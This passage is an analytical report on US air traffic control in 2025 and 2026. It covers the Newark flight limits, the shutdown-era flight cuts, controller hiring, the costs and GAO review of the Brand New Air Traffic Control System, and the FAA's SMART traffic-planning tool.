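The FAA also installed a temporary satellite system in Philadelphia and kept it in place after the switch to fiber. Duffy said it would let controllers keep talking to aircraft and to one another if both fiber connections failed, but he did not promise that it would preserve the radar picture. The system addresses the more dangerous part of the April blackout, the half minute in which controllers could not reach pilots. It keeps controllers talking to pilots during a failure, whereas under AERA, the automation plan of the 1980s, a computer was to send backup clearances when a facility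 failed.

The local STARS hub in Philadelphia was still to come in July. In 2024, two people familiar with the FAA's internal estimates told The Air Current that moving all of Newark's radar data onto Philadelphia's system would take at least five years. The blackouts may have made the work more urgent, or the hub may have been a smaller job than the full move. The hub would process radar data closer to the controllers, who would still separate the aircraft themselves.

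## May 2025 to 2026: cutting flights and hiring controllers

On May 14, 2025, five days after the second Newark blackout, the FAA called the airlines together to agree on fewer flights. Competitors who jointly limit what they sell risk breaking antitrust law, so Justice Department officials monitored the talks. The FAA also met separately with seven carriers over three days, according to its *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025).

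### The limits at Newark

The talks led to the May 20 limits of 56 flights an hour during the runway construction and 68 at other times, down from 77. Each limit was split evenly between arrivals and departures. The FAA's explanation of the limits did not include a calculation based on the number of controllers.

The FAA's plans from before the blackouts provide a second estimate of how much of the cut was due to the runway work. In November 2024, the agency asked airlines to keep to about 70 flights an hour for the first part of the day during the construction, and 62 in the evening. It therefore expected the runway work alone to reduce traffic by 7 to 15 flights an hour. The order cut another 6 to 14, which is a rough measure of the reduction due to the staff shortage and the outages.

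The FAA has since changed the limit once and extended it twice.

| Period | Flights per hour | Certified controllers in Area C when the FAA set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| May 20 to June 15, 2025 | 56 | 24 of a target of 38 |
| June 16 to October 25, 2025 | 68 | 24 of 38 |
| October 26, 2025 to October 24, 2026 | 72 | 22 of 46 |
| October 25, 2026 to October 30, 2027 | 72 | 28 of 46 |

(On some weekends in late 2025, further runway work brought the limit back down to 56. The count of 24 is from the June order, while the FAA gave news outlets a figure of 22 at about the same time.)

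That September, the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025) raised the limit to 72, even though the agency found that staffing had not materially changed since May. The FAA must have had a reason other than the number of certified controllers, perhaps the new fiber lines or trainees who could by then work some positions. It still extended the limits for a year to allow more time to bring in and train controllers.

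By September the FAA had also raised Area C's staffing target from 38 controllers to 46. The 54 percent staffing level it reported two months later was therefore probably about 25 certified controllers, not the 21 it would have been under the old target, which suggests the number had begun to rise.

The FAA considered a lottery to distribute the four extra flights an hour, but gave them back in proportion to what each airline had given up in May. An airline that exceeds its allowance can be liable for up to $75,000 per flight. United, which operates roughly two-thirds of Newark's flights, supported the limits and asked the FAA to extend them. United had given up many flights, but the September order also protects it from competitors by barring new scheduled service. Spirit, a low-fare carrier, wanted the FAA to stop any one airline from holding more than half of the peak-hour flights. The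 FAA replied that this would require a change in regulations.

By September 2025 Newark had reported significantly fewer delays, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The lower limits on flights probably helped, but the runway had also reopened and the FAA had replaced the unreliable data line. When the FAA extended the limits in June 2026, only 75 percent of Newark's arrivals were on time, according to AVweb's *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*.

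Chris Sununu, the head of Airlines for America, told the Senate in *Flying on Empty* (2025) that since October 2023 the controller shortage had led airlines to fly 10 percent less across the New York area, not only at Newark. The FAA lets them make these cuts without losing their claim to the flights later. Kennedy and LaGuardia also have hourly caps on flights, which the FAA has extended to October 2028. But the FAA (2026) justified Kennedy's cap by saying that airlines want more flights than the airport can handle, and more controllers would not necessarily solve that problem.

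### Forty-three days without pay

The federal government shut down on October 1, 2025, because Congress had not passed a budget. The shutdown lasted 43 days, the longest in US history. Controllers had to keep working. NATCA's president said in *Written Testimony of Nick Daniels* (2025) that they received one partial paycheck and then missed two full ones. Many took second jobs, and a growing number did not come to work.

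The FAA tracks such absences through "staffing triggers", which facilities report when they are short of controllers. It normally responds by slowing traffic. Facilities across the country usually report fewer than ten triggers a day, but on November 8 they reported a record 81.

Staffing problems had caused 5 percent of delay minutes systemwide from January to September. Sununu, citing FAA data, said the share rose to 16 percent in October and 62 percent in November. Between October 1 and early November, his group's member airlines had more than 30,000 staffing-related delays, or about 800 a day, but canceled only about 400 flights because of staffing.

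On November 5 Duffy announced that airlines would have to cut flights at 40 of the busiest airports by 10 percent. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required cuts of 4 percent on November 7, 6 percent on November 11, 8 percent on November 13 and 10 percent on November 14. The cuts applied to domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Even a 10 percent cut would have been much smaller than the drop in 1981, when traffic was still a quarter below normal two days into the strike.

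Airlines chose which flights to cancel and sent the FAA a list every day. The FAA could reject a list if the cancellations fell too heavily on some communities or hours of the day. It also reduced controllers' other work by letting short-staffed facilities refuse services such as practice approaches and help for parachute flights, and by restricting commercial space launches to nighttime.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told lawmakers in a letter that slowing traffic day by day, as the agency does for ordinary shortages, was no longer enough, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf Times. Slowing traffic spreads the same flights over more hours, while canceling flights reduces the number controllers have to handle.

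### Who chose 10 percent, and on what evidence

Bedford and the FAA's chief counsel signed the order. Duffy said the FAA's safety team had brought him the recommendation, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. At the announcement, he said Bedford's staff had been "crunching data" for the previous day or two, according to a Rev transcript. On a call that day, airline executives asked Bedford whether the FAA had seen risks they did not know about. He replied that the decision was the FAA's and the cuts were not negotiable, according to AviationPros' *Some Airline CEOs Pushed Trump Officials to Justify Flight Cuts*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the call.

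The order cites voluntary safety reports from October and signs of stress in the data for the 40 airports, but gives no numbers. Duffy said that aircraft were getting too close together in the air, that more aircraft or vehicles were entering runways when they should not, and that pilots were complaining that controllers seemed stressed or slow to respond. Fortune (2025) reported that he declined to release the data behind these statements.

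Critics suspected that the administration was cutting flights to press Democrats to end the shutdown. Democrats on the House Transportation Committee wrote to Duffy and Bedford asking for more information. After a briefing on the data, Rick Larsen, the committee's leading Democrat, told The Air Current that he largely agreed with the FAA's reasoning. His agreement is better evidence for that reasoning than anything Duffy said, because Larsen had a political reason to object. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, also supported the cuts.

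The case for reducing traffic was therefore probably sound, but nobody has publicly explained why the figure should be 10 percent, and officials seem to have chosen a round number by judgment. The government had not released its full risk assessment by December. Bedford's letter that month mentioned more near misses but gave no data on them, according to NewsNation's *FAA head vows to maintain safety measures* (2025). AVweb's *Duffy* reported that Duffy said he might raise the figure to 15 or 20 percent if more controllers stayed away.

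### How far the cuts went

The FAA froze the cuts at 6 percent on November 12, so they never reached 10 percent. It lowered them to 3 percent on November 15 and ended them on November 17. The table compares the cuts with the number of staffing triggers, using figures from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025) and the FAA (2025).

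| November 2025 | Required cut | Staffing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, November 8 | 4% | 81 |
| Tuesday, November 11 | 6% | 11 |
| Wednesday, November 12 | 6% | 4 |
| Friday, November 14 | 6% | 6 |
| Saturday, November 15 | 3% | 8 |
| Sunday, November 16 | 3% | 1 |

Controllers came back to work, and triggers fell from 81 to 11. The flight cuts can't explain much of that drop, because removing one flight in 20 does not make up for having too few controllers. Most of the drop came before the shutdown ended on November 12, but the Senate had passed a funding bill on November 10, so controllers could expect to be paid soon. AVweb reported that Duffy's department also planned to review attendance when deciding who would get bonuses.

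The FAA justified the flight cuts with data on near misses and other safety problems, but published mainly staffing figures when it ended the cuts. The department called low staffing triggers "a leading indicator for key safety trends." That is plausible, but outsiders can't check whether near misses also fell.

From November 7 to 12, the airlines in Sununu's trade group canceled more than 7,100 flights for staffing reasons, compared with about 400 in the previous five weeks. On November 12, the FAA's order accounted for 99.8 percent of these cancellations. Delays also rose to about 2,600 a day, though they would probably have been worse without the cuts. The order left passengers with canceled flights but lightened the load on the controllers who did come to work.

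Another shutdown began on January 31, 2026, but lasted only four days, according to NATCA (2026).

### The hiring drive

The FAA kept its academy in Oklahoma City open throughout the 43-day shutdown and continued to hire, which Daniels said it had never done in a shutdown before. It avoided the kind of training gap that followed the 2018–2019 shutdown.

The FAA hired 2,026 new controllers in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. This met its goal and was two-thirds above the yearly average for 2013 to 2023. In December 2025, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the agency planned to hire at least 8,900 through 2028 (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration*). That total probably includes the 2,026, in which case the FAA needs to hire about 2,300 a year from 2026 to 2028.

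The academy can teach only so many people at once, so the FAA added nine colleges to a program that lets them offer the same training. Their graduates can go straight to a facility. This reduces the academy's load, but certified controllers at the facilities still have to train every newcomer on live traffic. Daniels told the Senate that tower simulators had cut training times by 27 percent.

Flying reported in May 2025 that the government had also promised higher salaries and bonuses. Higher pay during training may attract better applicants, but the benefit takes years to arrive. Paying experienced controllers to put off retirement works at once because they are already certified, but there are few of them to persuade. If bonuses had kept all 185 controllers who retired in 2024 for another year, the FAA would have made up about 5 percent of the shortage by the union's measure, or 12 percent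 of the gap between certified controllers and the FAA finance office's lower target.

If the FAA hires 8,900 people over four years, 57 percent of them certify, as GAO's data suggest, and 800 certified controllers leave each year, the net gain would be about 1,900 certified controllers. That would close the staffing gap as measured against the finance office's 2024 target, but less than half of the gap as measured by the union's method. The last of these recruits would not certify until after 2030.

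### Has the shortage shrunk?

Published estimates of the controller shortage varied widely in the second half of 2025. Shepardson put it at about 3,500 in July, Insurance Journal at about 3,000 in September, and AVweb at about 2,000 in November, the same month Daniels put it at 3,800. The FAA can't have gained 1,500 certified controllers in four months, so the estimates must use different targets or count different people.

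Because training takes years, by late 2026 the hiring drive had mainly increased the number of FAA trainees (2,529 in September 2025), not certified controllers (10,693). In May 2026 the FAA cut its staffing target by about 2,000, which reduced the shortage on paper far more than hiring had. At the House hearing in December 2025, the agency acknowledged that its staffing efforts did not fully meet its needs, according to AVweb's *Bedford Discusses ‘State of American Aviation’ in House Hearing*.

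Progress has been uneven at the facilities around New York. Area C grew from 22 certified controllers in September 2025 to 28 in June 2026, but the Philadelphia TRACON as a whole shrank from 82 to 74. If the FAA counted the same way both times, the number outside Area C fell from 60 to 46. N90, on Long Island, had 129 certified controllers, or 57 percent of its target of 226. The inspector general found that it had 54 percent of its target in 2023, when it still handled Newark. AVweb reported that the FAA does not expect N90 to reach 70 percent until after 2027.

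Controllers also continued to work overtime. In 2024, controllers at 40 percent of facilities worked a six-day week at least once a month, according to Daniels. This figure may be the origin of the much stronger and implausible claim that 41 percent of controllers work six ten-hour days a week.

### Are flight cuts only a stopgap?

Software that separates aircraft would take years to build and test, so the FAA had to handle these crises with what it already had. Its choice to cut flights may therefore reveal little about its long-term goals. This reasoning fits the shutdown, when the cuts lasted ten days and controllers who had stayed away over missing pay returned once they expected to receive it.

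The limits at Newark are harder to describe as an emergency measure. The FAA imposed them in May 2025 and they were to end that December, but the Department of Transportation has now extended them to October 2027. By then, flights around New York will have been reduced for four years, and the FAA's forecast for N90 makes another extension likely. In practice, the FAA has treated fewer flights as a long-term response to the shortage. It tied the September 2025 extension at Newark to controller training, and did not make a return to 77 flights an hour depend on new software. But the order lets the administrator raise the limit if there is capacity for more flights without significantly increasing delays, so a tool that created such capacity could also justify a higher limit.

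Hiring is a longer commitment, since a controller who joins at 25 in 2028 can work until the mandatory retirement age of 56, in 2059. If the FAA expected computers to take over keeping aircraft apart within a decade, it would have less reason to recruit 8,900 people, although it would still need many of them until the new system was ready. It could also shrink the workforce later by not replacing those who retire. The hiring plan is therefore good evidence of what the FAA expects to need in the 2030s, but weaker evidence of what it expects to need after that.

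The shortage can also delay automation. Daniels argues that the FAA needs enough certified controllers to develop and test new equipment and to learn how to use it. As a union president, he has an interest in making this argument, but training alone would take a lot of controllers' time. If a new system required three days of training for each of the 10,693 certified controllers, the training would take about 257,000 working hours, roughly what 160 controllers work in a year. A facility that already relies on overtime would have to cover its share with more overtime or handle fewer flights.

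## May 2025 to September 2026: the plan to rebuild the air traffic control system

While the FAA was limiting flights and hiring controllers, it began to replace most of the equipment they use. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced the program, the Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS), on May 8, 2025, ten days after the first Newark blackout of that spring and one day before the second. Duffy warned that without the program there would be "Newarks" in other parts of the country, according to News 12's *White House proposes major overhaul of air traffic control system*.

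Duffy also linked the plan to the January 29, 2025 collision between an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Eagle airliner on final approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, which killed 67 people. Some of the victims' relatives attended the announcement, as did the heads of the five largest airlines, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sean Duffy unveils FAA plan to modernize air travel* (2025).

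### What the Washington collision changed

Newark's controllers had lost their equipment, but old equipment was not the main problem in the Washington collision. In *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, Bedford told a Senate subcommittee in 2026 that "the issue was not a lack of data" and that the FAA had failed to act on warning signs it received before the collision.

The FAA then looked at other airports where helicopters routinely cross the paths of airliners, and concluded that it relied too heavily on visual separation. Under this procedure, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft can take over responsibility for staying clear of it. In March 2026 the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes in the airspace around busy airports. Controllers there must now use radar to keep helicopters and airplanes a set distance apart.

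The most direct response to the collision therefore moved a decision from pilots to controllers and gave controllers more work. The FAA used AI tools to analyze the traffic but gave software no part in separating the aircraft. It also reduced hourly arrivals at the Washington airport, as it later did at Newark. The new rule made working radar more important, because controllers can't apply radar separation without it.

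The National Transportation Safety Board also recommended that aircraft carry ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast. A Senate bill to require it failed in the House, where the chair of the transportation committee objected to the cost for owners of small aircraft. Officials did not mention ADS-B In at an April 2026 summit on the rebuilding, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Progress on New ATC System Shown at Modern Skies Summit*. Duffy cited the collision there, but little in the rebuilding program would have helped the two crews see each other.

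### Replacements the FAA had already planned

Most of the equipment on Duffy's list was due for replacement before either event. In January 2023 a failure of the system that sends safety notices to pilots stopped departures nationwide. It delayed nearly 10,000 flights and led to more than 1,300 cancellations, according to *FAA Modernization Faces Cost and Schedule Risks*, by the consulting firm Arch Street (2026). Later that year the FAA assessed all 138 of its air traffic control systems. It rated 51 unsustainable and 54 potentially unsustainable, GAO reported in September 2024. These 105 systems were 76 percent of the total, and 58 of them were critical to safety and efficiency. The ratings reflect how hard a system is to maintain, for example because spare parts are scarce, and don't predict when it will fail.

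The FAA's plans to replace these systems were slow. GAO told Congress that, as of May 2024, the agency was at least 6 to 10 years from completing planned replacements for the systems that worried auditors most, and had no replacement project for four of them. Nine projects that GAO examined would take an average of 12 years and 8 months to deploy.

Duffy's plan gave several existing projects earlier deadlines. The FAA had been on course to finish moving its radios and voice equipment to internet technology in 2037, according to the aviation blog View from the Wing (*Trump Administration's Big Fix for Air Traffic Control Released*). The agency had launched the Surface Awareness Initiative, which shows tower controllers the traffic on their airfield, in June 2024. The Department of Transportation's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System* (2025) promises only to speed up two other projects, text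 messages to cockpits and new information screens.

Even the funding was being planned before the blackouts could have had much influence. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported its spending proposal on April 30, 2025, two days after the first blackout, and must have prepared most of it earlier. That week the committee put the cost of modernization at $12.5 billion, the amount Congress appropriated in July. The collision may have influenced the committee, and the Newark blackouts probably made the final vote easier.

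### What the FAA is replacing

The table compares the quantities in the May 2025 plan with those in the FAA's *Brand New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS) Fact Sheet* (2025), from December 2025. The original quantities come from the Department of Transportation's summary and the FAA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Plan to Build Brand New* (2025). Most of the September figures come from *Bedford* (Ryan, 2026), which reports Bedford's testimony to a House subcommittee. The April figures come from *The BNATCS State of Play* (Fischer, Inman and colleagues, 2026), in which lawyers at Holland & Knight describe a briefing.

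| Equipment | May 2025 plan | December 2025 plan | Progress | Effect on controllers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications connections | 4,000 | 5,170 | More than 64% of copper replaced by September 2026 | Same information, fewer interruptions |
| Radios | 25,000 | 27,625 | More than 400 sites converted by September 2026 | Clearer speech |
| Voice switches | 475 | 462 | More than 40 by April 2026 | More reliable calls |
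| Radars tracking aircraft in flight | 618 | 612 | Contracts awarded in January 2026 | Same kind of picture, fewer failures |
| Surface Awareness Initiative | 200 airports | 200 airports | 101 by September 2026 | New information about the airfield |
| Electronic flight strips | 89 towers | 89 towers | 17 by April 2026 | Flight details on screen instead of paper |
| New en route centers | 6 | 1 | Not yet built | Different workplace, perhaps different airspace |

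None of this equipment gives software the authority to separate aircraft. Most of it carries the same radar data and conversations as before, and only the surface displays give many controllers new information.

The FAA is replacing **copper lines** with fiber, satellite and wireless connections, as it did for Newark in July 2025. It had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 lines by May 2026 and 64 percent, or about 3,310, by the end of the summer, which is roughly 190 to 250 a month. At that rate it would finish by mid-2027 if the remaining sites are no harder. Bedford had promised to finish by the third quarter of 2027.

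**Radios and voice switches.** A voice switch connects a controller's headset to the right frequency or telephone line. The FAA had installed its first new switch by early December 2025 and more than 40 by late April 2026, about nine a month. It needs to install about 13 a month to finish by the end of 2028. Progress on radios is harder to judge because the plan gives a number of radios, while officials report the number of sites converted, and each site can have many radios.

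*US lacks funding to complete first phase of air traffic control reforms* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that GAO considers voice switches in control towers the riskiest replacement. The equipment is antiquated, some sites are large, and each site must run the old and new switches together during the change. A tower has to move every controller's conversations to the new switch without losing contact with a pilot, whereas an old fiber line can keep carrying data if the new one fails its first test.

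**Radars.** The Department of Transportation chose two manufacturers, RTX and Indra, to replace radars by June 2028. To meet that deadline, they would have to replace about 20 a month from the start of 2026. The FAA has 14 radar configurations, according to the department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Duffy & FAA Administrator Bedford Announce Radar Contracts* (2026), and having fewer would make it easier to stock parts and train technicians. New radars would not have prevented the Newark blackouts, which began with a failed line.

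**Surface surveillance.** On February 4, 2023, a FedEx aircraft in dense fog in Austin nearly landed on a Southwest airliner that was taking off with 128 people aboard, coming within 150 to 170 feet of it. Federal investigators partly blamed the lack of surface detection equipment that could have warned the controllers, according to the House committee. The Surface Awareness Initiative lets controllers see aircraft on the runway through fog, which could change their decisions. It shows only aircraft and vehicles that broadcast their position, so a truck without a transmitter would not appear.

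The FAA also plans to replace the surface radars at 44 airports. Another tool, Approach Runway Verification, gives controllers a visual and audible alert when an aircraft is lined up to land in the wrong place. The FAA launched it in March 2024 and had it at 77 airports by January 2025, before the Washington collision. It is advisory automation, like the conflict alert, so a controller still has to tell the pilot to abandon the landing.

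Besides installing electronic flight strips, the FAA wants more controllers to use the data link that sends text messages to cockpits. Under its plan, the link carries controllers' messages, though it could also carry clearances issued by software of the kind AERA's designers intended. Another project replaces information screens that still run on floppy disks and CDs, and a new flow management system is to replace the slow one that traffic planners use.

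**Facilities.** The May 2025 plan included six new en route centers, 15 new towers and 15 TRACONs built alongside them. The December fact sheet listed one new center and one new consolidated TRACON. Congress had provided $1.9 billion for new centers, $1 billion for TRACONs and $100 million to further realign and consolidate centers.

The Department of Transportation wanted to use some new buildings to combine hard-to-staff facilities, which could give them a larger shared pool of controllers. But controllers would have to move and perhaps requalify, and the relocation of Newark's approach control to Philadelphia had shown that many might refuse.

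### One platform for centers and TRACONs

In most of the FAA's documents, "automation" means the computers that process and display flight information, even when people make every decision. The Common Automation Platform is automation in this sense, but it would affect controllers more than anything else in the program would, because it would replace the main software on their screens.

En route centers use ERAM, and TRACONs and towers use STARS, though the two systems process much of the same information. In November 2025 the FAA (2025) asked companies how they would replace both with a single platform. In its May summary, the department had proposed a less ambitious change, going from three automation systems to two by 2028, with one for centers and one for TRACONs.

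The FAA said it would consider rebuilding its existing software, buying a product already in use in another country, or combining the two. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA seeks industry input on common automation platform* (2025) reports that vendors had to explain how their software would exchange live data with ERAM and STARS during the change, with no downtime, and how it would recover from faults. The FAA also asked whether they used AI and how they checked that it was safe. It wanted to be able to take its data elsewhere and perhaps obtain the source code, so that it would not depend on one supplier for decades.

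By August 2026 Thales, Collins Aerospace (a division of RTX) and Leidos were competing for the contract, according to Daleo (2026) in *FAA Still Billions Short of Funding Needed for ATC Data Automation*. Thales was offering a cloud-based platform that it said was AI-powered and would help controllers make decisions. But the FAA still needed about $10 billion more to pay for the work.

The platform could give controllers at centers and TRACONs the same flight data. It could also change what software recommends to them. Only en route controllers now have the conflict probe, and a shared platform might make it easier to give TRACON controllers something similar, though the developers would have to solve the old problem of false alarms near airports.

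Bedford describes the platform as the system controllers use "to monitor and guide flights", which leaves decisions about separation with them. A later version could include software that sends clearances by itself, and adding it would require less new equipment than AERA did in the 1980s. The FAA would still have to decide to give software that authority and show that people could take over if the software failed.

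Bedford also wants to move the system's computing from about 350 separate facilities to the cloud. This could help with failures like Newark's, because controllers at another facility might be able to take over if they had the same live data and were certified on the airspace. AERA's designers had proposed a similar arrangement.

But a shared platform could fail at centers and TRACONs everywhere at once, for example after a bad update. With ERAM and STARS, a software fault in one leaves the other working, although controllers may lose the automatic exchange of data between them. The FAA could lower the risk by updating a few facilities at a time and keeping a backup that runs different software. The backup would add cost and remove some of the simplicity that makes a single platform attractive.

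Duffy and Bedford also want software to resolve conflicts between flight plans before aircraft leave the gate, which could reduce how often controllers need to intervene. SMART, the FAA's AI planning tool, is part of this effort.

### The money and the deadline

Duffy would not give a price when he announced the plan. An industry coalition asked for at least $18.5 billion on top of the $12.5 billion the House committee had proposed, according to OPB's *Duffy unveils a modernization plan for air traffic control system* (2025). President Donald Trump signed the $12.5 billion into law on July 4, 2025, including $4.75 billion for telecommunications and $3 billion for radars. In December the FAA called the $12.5 billion a down payment and asked for another $20 billion.

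By September 2026 Bedford was asking for at least $10 billion more for the second phase. The earlier $20 billion request had included facilities, while the FAA's estimate of about $10.2 billion for the new automation systems in that phase did not, so the smaller request does not mean the program had become cheaper. The first phase had become more expensive. Bedford put it at $16 billion, $3.5 billion more than Congress had provided, and said the FAA was covering the difference from its regular equipment budget.

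GAO gave a lower figure for the first phase, $10.6 billion, because it counted only the installation of new systems. Congress had provided $9 billion for that work and the FAA was adding $1 billion from its budget, which left the agency $574 million short. If the FAA spends the other $3.5 billion from Congress on facilities, the total comes to about $14.1 billion, which leaves about $1.9 billion of Bedford's figure unexplained.

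The cost of telecommunications alone had risen 24 percent, from $4.75 billion to $5.91 billion. The larger number of connections may account for some of the increase, but that doesn't establish whether the FAA correctly estimated the cost of the original work.

In December 2025 the FAA hired Peraton, a defense and technology company, to coordinate the work under a $1.5 billion contract. Bedford told Congress that Peraton would earn a fixed profit of 3 percent, and up to another 6 percent for finishing on time and within budget. The FAA would hold back 3 percent to cover any damages. If these percentages apply to the whole contract, the fixed profit would be about $45 million and the additional profit up to $90 million.

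This gives Peraton a stronger reason to control costs than IBM had under the failed Advanced Automation System, when the government reimbursed most costs. But the increase in telecommunications costs was already more than 12 times Peraton's largest possible bonus, so withholding the bonus would recover little of an overrun. Rewards for speed could also encourage Peraton to install equipment before controllers are ready. The FAA says it will also judge the company on quality and the performance of the air traffic system, which should help if those measures count disruptions during installation.

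Officials have kept the deadline at the end of 2028 but reduced what they expect to finish by then. In December 2025 the FAA promised a complete new system, with automation as one of its main parts. By September 2026 the December 2028 deadline covered only the first phase, which consists mainly of communications, surveillance, weather and training equipment. The FAA had no date for starting or completing the second phase, which includes the software meant to replace ERAM and STARS.

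Government Executive's *Transportation touts air traffic control modernization, presses Congress for more funding* (2026) already described the program as "scaled-back" in April. Duffy said that month that the program was mostly on track to finish before Trump leaves office in January 2029. He may be right about the fiber and radios, but the Common Automation Platform is very unlikely to be finished by then, since it had neither a supplier nor funding 28 months before the end of 2028.

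Many members of Congress wanted to see results before providing more money. Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, supported at least another $20 billion but recalled the failure of earlier programs, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*. The president's 2027 budget request included no additional money for BNATCS because Duffy preferred to seek it through a separate spending bill. The Senate then approved a framework for such a bill that left no room for FAA funding.

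### What GAO found in September 2026

A House oversight subcommittee asked GAO to examine the program's progress, cost and schedule. GAO compared the FAA's planning documents with established practices and interviewed FAA officials. It published *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) on September 14, the day before Bedford asked a House subcommittee for more money. Arch Street noted that the report attracted new attention that November after a nationwide air traffic shutdown.

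GAO credited the FAA with progress, especially on fiber, and agreed that the old equipment urgently needed replacement. It objected to the cost estimate and the schedule.

The FAA had no lifecycle cost estimate for BNATCS, which would cover what the system will cost to buy, run and maintain over its useful life. In June 2026 officials gave GAO a rough figure for each program in the first phase but could not produce the analysis behind the figures. They acknowledged that the estimate left out the government's own costs, most of the cost of operating the new equipment and the entire second phase.

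These omissions matter because the FAA will have to keep paying for the equipment long after it has spent the installation money. A radio that is cheap to buy but expensive to maintain could take money from repairs elsewhere, and perhaps leave the next generation of equipment to grow as old as this one. Congress also can't sensibly compare the platform with other uses of $10 billion without knowing what the platform would cost to run.

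The FAA also lacked an integrated schedule for the first phase. It had 11,389 project schedules but had not linked them to show how a delay in one would affect the others. GAO found that the FAA had scheduled several projects at the same sites, generally without arranging them to limit disruption to controllers. Officials said they planned to fix this but could not say when.

Suppose a tower is due to get fiber in March, a voice switch in April and new radios in May, each on a separate schedule. If the fiber arrives six weeks late, the voice switch technicians may have nothing to connect the switch to, or may have to work at the same time as the fiber crew. Controllers would then have to learn and test two systems while still handling traffic. With a linked schedule, the FAA would see the clash as soon as the fiber was delayed and could move the other work before the crews arrived.

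In May 2026 the FAA launched a public website that tracks more than 10,000 of these projects and shows where work is happening, according to *FAA Launches ATC Modernization Dashboard* (2026), a notice from NATA, an aviation business group. Showing which unfinished job is delaying the rest would require a schedule that links them.

GAO recommended that the FAA prioritize a reliable lifecycle cost estimate for the whole program and a detailed integrated schedule for the first phase. The Department of Transportation partially agreed with both recommendations, and GAO maintained that the department should carry them out in full. Shepardson reports that the FAA told GAO the project "remains largely on plan", with more than 95 percent of specific tasks on plan.

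That figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. Finishing a task late at one small tower may do little harm, but a late communications line could delay 50 other installations that depend on it. The FAA can't readily tell how much the remaining tasks matter until it has linked the schedules. The count of completed tasks can also look good early on if crews do the simplest sites first.

### The case for speed and the case for planning

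Old equipment is already disrupting flights. Equipment problems caused about four times as many minutes of delay in 2025 as in an average year from 2010 to 2024, according to the FAA. If the agency planned for another two years, controllers would have to use more of the old lines and radios in the meantime. GAO itself criticized the FAA in 2024 for moving too slowly.

Earlier programs with long schedules had also failed. NextGen, the FAA's previous modernization effort, began in 2003 and aimed to move air traffic control from radar to satellite navigation and digital communications. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that it had delivered only 16 percent of its expected benefits after more than 20 years, according to Flying's *NextGen Stalls Out After $36 Billion Push*. Technology and traffic change during such a long program, and each new administration can change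 the program's priorities.

Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, said the agency usually takes 10 to 20 years for this kind of work and now has to do it in three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Air traffic control overhaul gains ground as safety concerns persist*. Her teams are working on several parts at once to save time. This approach suits equipment that the FAA can install at one site without waiting for another, such as a surface display or a fiber line with the old copper still in place.

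But running projects in parallel makes an integrated schedule more important, because more of them can interfere with each other. GAO concluded that the FAA was "buying delivery speed at the risk of cost uncertainty and potential disruptions". Controllers, already short-handed at many facilities, would bear much of that disruption.

The FAA kept changing the requirements for the Advanced Automation System, and that project is a strong warning against starting before settling what to build. The Common Automation Platform carries far more of this risk than replacing a copper line does. Engineers already know what a new line has to do, but for the platform the FAA must decide how to combine two large systems into one and how controllers will use the result.

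GAO called faster modernization critical and did not ask the FAA to stop work while it planned. The FAA could build a linked schedule while crews continued to lay fiber. Planning would take some staff time and might delay a few installations, but avoiding a single outage at a busy facility could make up for that. The FAA therefore has a good case for replacing lines and radios quickly, but urgency is a weak reason to proceed without the schedule GAO wants.

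Bedford's best argument for replacing the software quickly too is that the FAA will otherwise have "a highly reliable yet still grossly inefficient" system. New radios alone will not help a controller handle more aircraft. But the existing software still works, and once the lines and radars feeding it are more reliable, the FAA will have more time to choose and test a replacement.

The FAA could run the new platform beside ERAM at one center and beside STARS at one TRACON before using it to control traffic. Controllers could compare the two displays and practice switching back to the old system during a busy period. The trial would need experienced controllers for many shifts, so the FAA would have to hold it at a facility that could spare them, then repeat the hardest tests at one as busy as Newark's.

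## April to December 2026: an AI tool for planning traffic flow

In 2026 the FAA bought Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), a new tool for the people who plan traffic, though it had no money for the platform meant to replace the software on controllers' screens. The Air Current revealed the SMART project in April. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was leading it personally, and Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing to build the tool. SMART went into use that September.

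Bedford complained that airlines schedule flights however they want, a "free for all" that controllers have to sort out, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA Administrator*. Suppose 40 flights are due to enter a sector in half an hour, but it can handle only 30. Someone has to delay or reroute ten of them, and some may already be in the air by then. Bedford wanted software to find such overloads while the aircraft were still at the gate.

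The companies did not propose to keep aircraft apart. Ogozalek and Pawlyk (2026) reported in Politico, in *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, that one participant said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions". Two of the three vendors told the reporters that controllers would keep making the second-by-second decisions.

### Two systems under one contract

On June 22 the FAA chose Air Space Intelligence to build SMART and a second system, Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS). The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, according to *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026). That is about $73 million a year, a little over a quarter of what the FAA spent on controller overtime in 2025.

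FMDS is the new data system for the national Command Center. It estimates present and future traffic from flight plans, airline schedules and live positions, and compares that traffic with how many flights the airports and airspace can handle. Until now, staff have often had to collect this information from numerous screens and spreadsheets, according to the FAA's announcement of the award, *MODERN SKIES* (2026). SMART, an addition to FMDS, uses the data to recommend routes and departure times.

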